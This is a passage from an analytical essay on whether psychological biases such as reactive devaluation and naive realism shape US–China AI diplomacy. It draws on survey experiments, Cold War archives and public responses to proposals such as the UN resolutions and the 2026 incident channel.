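An agreement that requires little of either government may achieve little, however. Kimmel observes that both governments may want to talk without doing anything, perhaps to look responsible or to delay binding rules. During the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a line meant for such emergencies. Success therefore depends on the two countries using the incident channel as well as setting it up.

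Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six participants in Track II dialogues, the unofficial talks between experts, to rate twelve topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software, a better-than-even chance of progress. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The survey is still useful because it recorded expectations before the September summit, so readers can check them against later results.

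McGuire wrote that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. That prediction already looks doubtful, because in November Bessent reported a much broader understanding about human involvement in military decisions. It may still prove right if "involvement" turns out to require little, since a commander could approve an AI system's choices without giving up much speed.

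### How perceptions enter the calculation

The psychological reply is that governments have to estimate their interests, and bias can distort those estimates. In the chips-for-safety example, Washington has to estimate *p*, the chance that China complies, and *h*, the damage that looser controls would do. Naive realism could lower its estimate of *p*, and a fixed-pie belief could raise its estimate of *h* to equal everything China gains. The two countries' interests would then appear to conflict, although the estimates would partly reflect misperception.

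Former Biden officials, for example, had led Mallaby to expect little Chinese concern about AI safety, but people Mallaby met in China raised the subject without prompting. The trip included only about 30 conversations in eight days, and Mallaby's translator warned that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything except accelerate. Singer offers firmer evidence that Chinese work on safety has grown, noting that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. An American estimate from 2024 could therefore be out of date even if nobody was irrational. Sheehan, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects that leaders who cannot see what the other country is doing will assume it is sacrificing safety to win the race.

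Better information would not remove every conflict. The United States could learn that China takes AI accidents seriously and still refuse to sell it chips for military use, and China could believe that American fears are sincere and still reject inspectors in its laboratories.

#### Evidence that could decide

Refusals alone are weak evidence that interests decide, because analysts can easily find an interest that explains a refusal after the fact. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China strongly prefers arms control on AI, partly because it is behind and intends to cheat. McGuire argues that China resists limits because it is behind. Either could be right, but if being behind explains both wanting an agreement and refusing one, it predicts neither. To test the view, analysts would have to state each government's interests before seeing how it responds.

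Researchers could look for cases in which only one thing changes. If better monitoring makes a previously rejected rule acceptable while its author and terms stay the same, verification was probably the obstacle. If the rule becomes acceptable when officials receive accurate information about the other country's safety work, their earlier perceptions mattered. Internal records would help show whether officials privately thought an offer was a trick, or thought it was sincere but required giving up too much. Historians have such records for parts of the Cold War, but not yet for these AI talks.

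The best test of this view would be a rule with clear benefits that either side could check on its own. If officials rejected the rule when their rival proposed it but accepted it when someone else did, neither doubts about compliance nor the rule's content could easily explain the difference.

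## Whether findings from ordinary citizens apply to governments

Nobody seems to have tested government officials for reactive devaluation. The best-known experiments used pedestrians, students and members of the Israeli public, who had no staff to advise them and nothing to negotiate. How well the results apply to the US and Chinese governments depends on how reliably the effect appears among ordinary people and on whether officials respond in the same way.

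### When a rival's approval made no difference

The 2006 telephone survey about the Geneva Accords is the clearest case in which the expected effect did not appear. The researchers randomly varied whether each imagined poll showed a majority in favour, showed a majority against, or gave no information. They predicted that Palestinian support would make Israelis less favourable to the plan, but it affected neither Israelis' opinion of the plan nor their votes.

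Opinion on participants' own side mattered much more. When told that most Israelis opposed the accords, 39% would have voted for them, compared with 51% when told nothing about Israeli opinion and 57% when told that most Israelis approved. Participants seemed to prefer that the two peoples agree, even in opposing the accords, since 52% would have voted for them when told that majorities of both peoples were opposed.

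The imagined polls changed beliefs about Palestinian opinion by only half a point on a seven-point scale, but that weak effect can't fully explain the result. The Israeli polls changed beliefs about Israeli opinion by the same amount, from 2.7 to 3.2, but shifted the vote by 18 points.

With about 140 people in each group answering the question about voting, the survey might still easily have missed a modest effect, such as a real difference of ten points. It would have been unlikely to miss a penalty as large as the 36 points in the 1986 arms survey.

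This does not make the survey a failed replication of the earlier experiments, because endorsing a text is different from writing it. An author may have hidden something in the terms, whereas a supporter only accepts terms that somebody else chose. Unofficial delegations from both peoples wrote the Geneva Accords, so participants had no rival author to suspect. American officials would be in roughly the same position if Beijing welcomed an AI rule that Singapore had drafted, but they would be closer to the pedestrians questioned in 1986 if Beijing had drafted the rule itself.

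The experiment with news reports gave the opposite result, since Israeli Jews rated an Israeli concession more favorably when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006) found that the news affected doves but not hawks, which is odd if devaluation comes mainly from hostility. Perhaps the hawks already rated the concession too low for any news to lower it further. In the telephone survey, by contrast, hawks and doves responded to the polls in the same way.

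The two studies differ in ways that might account for this. Maoz's participants judged something Israel would give up, while the accords promised a whole peace agreement. A press report that the other side has said yes is also more definite than a hypothetical poll. If Maoz's result holds more widely, it is a problem for negotiators, because they would normally count on doves to support a deal.

### Replications and party cues

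There is apparently no meta-analysis of reactive devaluation and no large, preregistered replication of the 1986 survey. Related biases are better supported, with a meta-analysis of the hostile media effect and a large replication of the bias blind spot.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) is the nearest thing to a strong modern test. It reports three large experiments on tendencies that psychologists link to hawkish choices, including reactive devaluation, and compares people who decided alone with people who decided in groups. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. This is good evidence that the effect was not peculiar to Americans in the 1980s, although one team's experiments are no substitute for independent replications.

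There is much more research on party cues, in which people judge a policy after learning which party or politician backs it. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which American students judged generous and strict welfare policies. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the policy, they largely followed their own party, whatever the policy said. They also denied that the party had influenced them, much as the bias blind spot would predict.

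In later experiments, the political scientist Stephen Nicholson (2012) found that people supported a policy less when it carried the name of the other party's leader, but hardly more when it carried the name of their own. The 1986 survey shows the same imbalance when the effects are measured in percentage points.

People who know the source of a message may still consider its content, though. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) showed 4,531 Americans arguments about 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position moved opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people were told the leader's position. If officials react similarly, improving a draft from Beijing would still increase support for it in Washington, even if Beijing's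 name reduced that support.

Party cues are an imperfect comparison because voters use them as shortcuts on issues they know little about, and a government with lawyers and engineers to read a draft has less need of a shortcut. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, also repeated a range of survey experiments with Ryan Brutger and others, and they found that richer context weakened the effects. An experiment that describes a treaty in two sentences may therefore overstate how much the author's name would matter to someone reading forty pages.

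### American and Chinese respondents

Most of this evidence comes from Americans and Israelis. The main study comparing Americans with Chinese citizens concerns security dilemma thinking, the tendency Jervis described to overlook how threatening one's own country's weapons look to others. Kertzer, Brutger and Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong published it in 2024. They ran parallel survey experiments in which each public judged the other, and found that the tendency was present in both and especially strong among the Chinese respondents.

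They also tested a popular remedy, having people consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. HKU's *Faculty members*, a university page summarising Quek's research, adds that the exercise can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. On AI, for example, an American who imagines how export controls look from Beijing may conclude that China has every reason to build its own chips as fast as possible, and therefore want tighter controls.

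*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that re-analyses data from American and Chinese experiments, reports, however, that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation. Both results could be right if perspective-taking calms most people but alarms those who already feel threatened. Nationalism had a more consistent influence in the preprint, predicting hawkish views throughout.

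Perspective-taking also seems to work on some people and not others. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, nearly 5,000 Americans judged a treaty, some after taking the perspective of a Chinese or Indian leader, and mainly independents and moderate Republicans changed their views. In a monograph for American policymakers, Abbe (2026) reviews behavioural research on the United States and China and warns that perspective-taking can amplify conflict. Abbe also finds that American and Chinese observers are prone to different biases, so a correction that helps one delegation may not help the other.

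Reminding people of reassuring facts has not done much better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to reduce the sense of threat:

- whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones
- trade between the two countries
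- nuclear weapons
- the fact that each side faces the same dilemma

None of the prompts easily reduced it. But they were only a few sentences in a questionnaire and had to counteract years of news coverage, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a working agreement or a long series of meetings could reduce it.

Some of Quek's other experiments come closer to showing that people devalue an offer, which is different from perceiving a threat. During the trade war, Quek and John Koo tested ways for the Chinese government to present a retreat as a win. According to HKU, some of these reduced the public backlash against backing down. But the American government could undermine Beijing's effort by describing the outcome as a win in the same terms, even if the United States was the one backing down. Like Maoz's doves, Chinese respondents seem to have liked an outcome less when the other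 side was pleased with it.

In an earlier experiment, from 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Most justifications for the concession, such as the cost of conflict to China's development, raised approval above the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when the leader gave way to American military threats, so people judged a retreat partly by what prompted it. They may have had a sound reason, since a country that yields to one threat can expect more, but an offer of a shared AI rule involves no such danger.

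Some people may resist an agreement because they care about relative gains, not because they misjudge its effects. In another trade-war experiment, Quek and Eddy Yeung found that when both countries stood to gain, people wanted their own to gain more, but concern for the other country offset this preference when that country stood to lose. Someone who cares about relative gains may agree that a rule helps both countries and still reject it because it helps China more, while someone with a fixed-pie belief thinks a rule that helps China must hurt the United States. Both would give the rule the same low rating in an ordinary attribution experiment.

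Chinese public opinion is an uncertain guide to what Beijing will do, because the government can change it. Quek and Samuel Chan tested messages that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The messages made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings didn't change. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless it was obvious to those citizens that the government was trying to persuade them. A leadership that wanted an AI agreement could probably overcome a good deal of public suspicion, but these surveys can't show whether leaders would first overcome their own suspicion.

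### Experiments on politicians and officials

A 2022 meta-analysis by Kertzer covered 162 treatments that researchers had tested on both ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, elites responded differently from the public to only 19 of the treatments, or 12%.

That finding is less reassuring than it seems, because any two groups will appear alike when a treatment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, set aside 23 treatments that were placebos or otherwise irrelevant. Of the other 139, only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. Elites and the public differed in 19 of those 30. That figure probably overstates the gap, because many of the elite samples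 were small, and in a small sample only an unusually large effect reaches significance.

Experiments on well-known psychological biases may carry over to officials better than political experiments in general. After merging similar treatments, Guntermann and Lenz separated those that tested well-established biases from the rest. Without correction for multiple comparisons, elites and the public differed in 5 of the 24 treatments on established biases, compared with 27 of the 66 others. However, 24 treatments are not many, and they cover a range of biases.

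There is little sign that expertise protects officials from these biases. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, judged how determined another state was after it sent a costly signal. The signals influenced the politicians, as they did the public. How credible a politician found them depended on that person's general outlook on foreign policy, but not on military or political experience. The experiment concerned determination to fight rather than willingness to cooperate, but the result is consistent with the hostile media study, in which students who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side.

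Officials differ from the public less than their jobs suggest. Kertzer's analysis also included American foreign policy surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjusting for demographic characteristics. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from demographic differences between elites and the public.

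Chinese officials are largely missing from this research. Chinese negotiators may be more or less suspicious than the Chinese public, and experiments on Israeli legislators can't show which.

### Advisers, careers and accountability

Governments usually make such decisions in groups. In experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups did not correct hawkish biases, although a group could in principle correct one member's mistake. Groups with a leader showed about as much bias as groups of equals. Diverse groups were no less biased than like-minded ones, but were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

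Groups may even be slower than individuals to change their minds. In a 2025 study, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less in response to new information. A committee that decides early that Beijing's warning-line proposal is a trick could need more evidence to change its mind than any of its members would alone.

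The choice of advisers matters too. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues examined 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish each participant was. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely a conflictual decision became, even after allowing for the president's own views. Including experienced people does not reliably prevent this, because experience can have both good and bad psychological effects on a group, as *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) points out.

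The best argument that officials are less prone to reactive devaluation is that they have more time to think. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue from four studies, including an experiment with time pressure, that people favour retaliation and shows of strength when they rely on quick intuition, and tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Treaty negotiators have months to consider a proposal, far longer than the minutes that pedestrians had in the 1986 study. But none of the four studies measured reactive devaluation, so it is an inference that more time would reduce it.

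Officials also have to justify themselves to other people. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that this accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they don't know their audience's views. People who know those views tend to say what the audience wants to hear.

*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals. Their views of China varied noticeably, which counts against the common idea of a hawkish consensus in Washington. But many of them perceived groupthink, or "hawkflation". An adviser who privately considers a Chinese draft reasonable might therefore criticise it in a meeting. This would have the same effect on the agreement as reactive devaluation, even though the adviser had judged the draft correctly.

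The public may be less hostile to an agreement than officials assume. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public, Kertzer and colleagues found that elites overestimated how isolationist the public was and underestimated how much an international organisation's position would sway it. A president could therefore turn down an AI agreement for fear of a public backlash that would not have happened.

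### How US policymakers judged Soviet reassurance

Archives record the judgments of real officials, whose mistakes could have serious consequences. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses archives to examine nine occasions when the Soviet Union tried to show the United States that its intentions were peaceful. It classes the American assessment as correct in five cases and incorrect in four.

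| Soviet signal | American assessment |
|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal, 10 May 1955 | Incorrect |
| Treaty ending the occupation of Austria, 1955 | Incorrect |
| Troop cuts, 1956 | Incorrect |
| Troop cuts, 1960 | Correct |
| SALT I, talks on long-range nuclear weapons | Correct |
| Basic Principles Agreement, a 1972 declaration on relations | Incorrect |
| Helsinki Accords on European security, 1975 | Correct |
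| SALT II, the next round of nuclear talks | Correct |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | Correct |

Five out of nine is about what chance would produce. But Bowen chose the cases to test competing theories, so the figure doesn't estimate how often American officials misjudge a rival. Officials can also be wrong because they trust a rival too much, not only because they trust it too little.

Bowen argues that American policymakers judged Soviet signals by political risk. They believed a signal when Soviet leaders had endangered their own position by acting against powerful groups at home, such as the military, but not when the leaders could pass the burden on to the population, even if that burden was large. The officials therefore distinguished between signals rather than discounting everything from Moscow, but a sincere leader might not meet their standard. A Soviet leader with firm control of the army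 could cut troops in good faith at little political risk, and American officials would have had trouble believing the signal.

Three of the four errors fell in 1955 and 1956, when John Foster Dulles was secretary of state. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied Dulles's public statements and reported in 1962 that his low opinion of the Soviet government hardly changed when its behaviour seemed less hostile. Dulles tended to attribute friendlier conduct to weakness. This fits a person who thought a sincere Soviet offer almost impossible, and Bayes' rule would have done little to change such a person's mind. Dulles left office in 1959, and the Americans judged the next case correctly. Their intelligence about the Soviet Union also improved greatly after 1960, so the change of personnel may explain only part of their better record.

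The closest Cold War parallel to the invented 72-hour rule is the Soviet proposal of May 1955, which accepted limits on troop numbers that Britain and France had put forward with American support. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it looked "too good to be true". That September, the United States placed a reservation on its earlier disarmament positions. Reactive devaluation would explain why Washington backed away from terms it had favoured, but so would a concern about cheating, because the Soviet Union acknowledged in the proposal that a country could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors. Washington may also have supported the limits only because it expected Moscow to refuse them.

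## What the record of US–China AI proposals shows

The private records of the AI talks are still closed, so the best available evidence is how each government has responded in public, especially when it has answered similar proposals from different sponsors. If a rival's authorship matters a great deal, we should expect Washington to be less receptive to a Chinese proposal than to a similar one from India or the United Nations, and Beijing to be less receptive to an American one.

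### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 each country led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted the American text, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, on 21 March. China was among its 123 co-sponsors (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). The Chinese text, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, urged rich countries to help poorer ones develop and use AI. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States (Razdan, *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*).

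Neither country was quick to back the other's resolution. China joined the American text "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The Chinese draft, United Nations' *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), was dated six days before the vote and did not include the United States in its first list of co-sponsors. That list included Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, so American diplomats may have had reasons to wait that were unrelated to China.

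A government can sign late because it distrusts the author, or just because it is still bargaining. The American text went through plenty of bargaining. Axios' *U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote* (2024) reports that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support since December, and that the Americans accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. So by March, the draft China was judging was no longer purely American.

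China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". Speaking to the same reporters, he condemned a proposed US rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. His different responses to the two American positions are evidence against blanket distrust.

The resolutions fit the view that governments judge proposals by their interests. Neither resolution was binding or required inspections, and refusing to sign would have looked bad to the developing countries whose support both governments wanted. This also makes the resolutions a weak test of bias. Each government had so little to lose by signing that it would have done so even if it had valued the proposal much less because the other wrote it.

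Ambiguous wording may also have helped, by letting both governments support the Chinese resolution while disagreeing about what it ruled out. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu argued on the day of its adoption that American restrictions did not foster one. The United States had co-sponsored the resolution while preparing the investment rule, so American officials presumably thought the two were compatible.

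### The incident channel

The incident channel is a better test because the idea came publicly from Washington at a bad time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The two governments still announced the channel five days after Bessent spoke. If Chinese officials discounted the proposal because it was American, they didn't discount it enough to reject it.

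However, the idea was already familiar in Beijing. On 3 September Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had recommended emergency contact points for AI. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had listed incident reporting and crisis communication among the areas for cooperation, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion. Chinese officials may therefore have seen Bessent's proposal as partly their own. They might have been more resistant to an American idea that no Chinese scholar had suggested.

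The proposal may also have changed during those five days. A notification system implies that each government should warn the other, but the announced "communication channel" only gives them a way to do so. It is unclear who chose the looser wording, or whether the negotiators thought the difference mattered. If Beijing agreed only after removing a duty to report, China accepted a version of an American idea that required little of it, and its interests explain both the quick agreement and the change in wording.

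Lim and Kok also quote Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, who said the system would require the two sides only to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities", not to trust each other first. Sun does not speak for the Chinese government, but this is a plausible reason for it to agree to the system.

### A Chinese organisation and an American partnership

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, gives the United Nations the central role and calls for rules based on broad consensus rather than the wishes of a few countries. The United States did not directly endorse a UN-centred approach after the 2024 Geneva talks, and seemed wary even of words such as "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs.

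China has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI. Xiao writes that some people in American policy circles interpret WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica. Pax Silica may have influenced what WAICO became, but it can't have inspired the original idea.

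Jervis argued that governments tend to overestimate how far a rival's actions are aimed at them, and this may be an example. The evidence is only modest, though, because Xiao does not name the Americans who held this view. They could also have disliked an organisation based in Shanghai without misjudging China's motives, because a country that hosts an international body usually gains some influence over it.

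To know whether Chinese sponsorship itself was the problem, we would need to see how Washington treats similar plans from others.

### Trump's answers to different sponsors

On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States would not allow anyone to "control and stifle" AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". "Globalist" is closer to how other US officials talk and would limit the objection to international rules, whereas "robust" would also include strict American laws.

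Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks when he met Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's speech, but Trump gave the speech before the meeting, so he was not responding to what Xi said there. He may have had in mind Xi's July call for shared governance rules and technical standards, or the many similar proposals from others.

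| Proposal | Main sponsor | Trump administration's response |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France | Did not sign |
| UN scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | UN secretary-general | Voted against |
| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | Signed |
| Shared rules and standards, July 2026 | China | Opposed global regulation |
| New AI oversight bodies, discussed before the December 2026 G20 summit | No single sponsor | Planned to ask members not to create any |

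The United States opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI even though the secretary-general sponsored it and the panel cannot regulate anyone. Its 40 members assess the science of AI. According to a United Nations meeting record, 117 countries voted to appoint them, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. China voted in favour, but so did American allies in Europe and Asia.

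China's support did not make a proposal unacceptable either. Both countries signed the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to TIME. Speaking about the AI Dialogue in September, he welcomed diplomacy but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Earlier, a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to set up AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

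The content of a proposal therefore predicts the administration's response better than its sponsor does. The administration has signed a declaration and agreed to talks, but it opposes international bodies and rules. This pattern favours the interests view, if "interests" includes a belief that international rules would slow American companies. Trump gave a related reason in May, when an interviewer asked about guardrails with China. He said it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other", though he also said he wanted some.

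None of this rules out reactive devaluation. If Washington rejects every international AI body, its decisions can't show whether it also holds Chinese authorship against a proposal. The proposals in the table also differ in content, so comparing the responses to them doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. And some officials may dislike the UN itself as a source. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution in 2024, even though the resolution gave the UN system "an important role" in helping countries build AI capacity. Less than two years later, the United States opposed a UN panel of scientists. The change of administration is probably the main reason, but the new administration may object to the UN's authorship as well as to its authority.

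### American safety plans as containment

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Cai said in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

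Cai objected to one country writing rules for both, and an American would probably object to the same arrangement in reverse. But Cai did propose that the two countries exchange methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). Cai's position fits the view that interests decide, and it also reflects some reasonable suspicion.

A dispute in September looks more like bias. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development to allow more work on safety. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" designed to give the United States an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" designed to help China.

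These charges resemble the responses in the hostile media study, in which supporters of Israel and of the Arab states each thought the same news coverage favoured the other side. The comparison is inexact because Trump was talking about fears of AI in general and the Chinese critics about Amodei in particular. Both charges could be right if they concern different plans, since China would catch up if only American companies slowed down, but the United States would keep its lead if both countries slowed down together.

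Amodei's essay gave Chinese critics some grounds to suspect a wish to keep China behind, because it argued that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. But Amodei also argued that regulation would need cooperation between the two countries, so someone in Washington who feared a one-sided slowdown must have overlooked this or expected China to cheat. Both reactions make most sense if the two sides construed the slowdown differently, each picturing the version that would hurt it most.

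### Whether each side treats its own conduct as neutral

Naive realism should also lead each government to describe its own actions as a plain response to the facts and to attribute the other's to bias or ambition.

#### Export controls

In April 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the chip controls as narrow measures to protect national security and denied that they were a technology blockade. Chinese officials describe American restrictions as an attempt to keep others down. Fu said the investment rule would "divide the world" over AI standards. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

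The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a chip control can both deny computing power to the Chinese military and slow down Chinese companies. American statements support both purposes. Trump has described staying ahead of China as his chief concern in AI, according to Berkowitz. A Chinese official who doubts that the controls are only about security is therefore drawing on the American president's own statement.

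Both countries also restrict each other's technology on security grounds. Xiao mentions American limits on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. A Chinese national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Oskamp's students judged similar American and Soviet actions by different standards, and officials could easily do the same here. But a government's import restriction is a bigger step than one company's ban, so judging them differently isn't necessarily a double standard.

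George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the AI competition. This would be an example of the bias blind spot if Chinese officials see the fixed-pie belief only in Americans, though some Americans may in fact hold it.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of distilling leading American models. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

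Whether the firms ran large campaigns to collect model outputs is largely a question of fact, unlike the purpose of export controls. The American companies should have records of who used their models, how often and from which accounts. It would be a mistake to treat the two governments' statements as equally biased, because one of them may be right.

Some of the dispute is about words, though. When a company collects a model's answers through thousands of accounts, one person might call it theft and another a breach of the terms of service. The commerce ministry's earlier complaint about double standards suggests that Americans tolerate similar conduct from their own side, whereas calling the accusations "groundless" denies that the Chinese firms did what the agencies described. More evidence about the accounts could settle whether the campaigns took place, but not whether "malicious" is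 the right word for them.

Government involvement is harder to establish because "awareness" could mean anything from an official reading a news story to a ministry directing the work. People who already think Beijing controls every large Chinese company will tend to assume the government directed the work, while those who see the companies as commercial rivals will tend to assume it was barely involved.

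#### Geneva

Both governments called the 2024 talks constructive, but people on each side later explained the lack of results in ways that favored their own country.

McGuire contrasted American experts with Chinese diplomats who complained about chips. Xiao writes that Beijing has consistently wanted "substantive technical engagement rather than politicized discussions". The American and Chinese accounts each describe their own side as technical and the other as political. Xiao was describing China's general position, not Geneva alone, but this parallel is still one of the clearest signs of naive realism in the record.

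The facts partly support each account. China's delegation was led by diplomats rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. But the Americans raised the misuse of AI "including by China", which Chinese diplomats could hardly have seen as a neutral technical topic. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing mainly wanted the talks to stabilise relations, while Washington wanted them to manage AI risks. If so, each side's choice of delegates and topics would make sense for its own purpose but look unserious given the other's, even without much bias on either side.

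#### The Dialogue's name

The United States calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention the agreement on terms that the White House announced. Each text puts its own country first, which is ordinary diplomatic practice.

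Trump considers the new term, "super intelligence", "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times. This is a small example of naive realism, because he treats a personal preference as a matter of accuracy. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump uses the new term, while Xi speaks of AI. Beijing seems to treat it as Trump's term rather than one both countries have adopted.

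The mismatch has three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the term and Chinese officials later ignored his agreement. He may have made a polite remark that the Americans took for agreement. Or the White House may have overstated what happened. Nobody outside the room can tell which is right, and only the second explanation involves an honest misunderstanding.

The difference in terminology has not prevented cooperation, but it could cause trouble later. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and EconoTimes took Trump's "SI" to mean that. The administration uses "SI" for all AI. If an ordinary AI model disrupted a hospital network, a Chinese official who knew only the researchers' meaning might not recognize it as an "SI incident". A shared definition of an incident would remove the problem, whichever name each government preferred.

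### Rhetoric and belief

These statements were all public, and officials often make public statements for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. A government would call an embarrassing accusation "groundless" whether or not it was true, and would call a disappointing meeting "constructive" if it wanted another one. The paired accounts show that each side presents its own conduct as reasonable, but governments would do this even if every official privately had doubts.

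Xiao criticises Washington for seeking cooperation while expanding sanctions, but also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda for the Dialogue. The criticism of Beijing is better evidence of a sincere opinion than another complaint about chips, because it does not help Xiao's own side. It also shows that an expert from one side of a rivalry can notice faults on both, although a scholar has more freedom to mention them than a negotiator does.

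Judging by what the two governments did next, their harshest words in September were probably aimed at audiences at home. China agreed to the incident channel 17 days after the distillation accusation. At Shenzhen, Trump denounced attempts to control AI, and the next day Bessent reported the agreement on military decisions. If either government had believed that concern about AI safety was a plot by the other, it would have been odd to set up talks on the subject two weeks later.

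But agreeing to talk commits a government to little, so it does not prove trust either. A government could attend talks even if it thought the other side's safety concerns were fake.

### Experiments on AI policy

An attribution experiment could measure the effect of authorship without access to private records. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which reports an American survey from 2018, describes an experiment that comes fairly close. All participants read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some also read one of three short news articles:

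- a National Security Council official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- a warning that the race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same kind of warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%.

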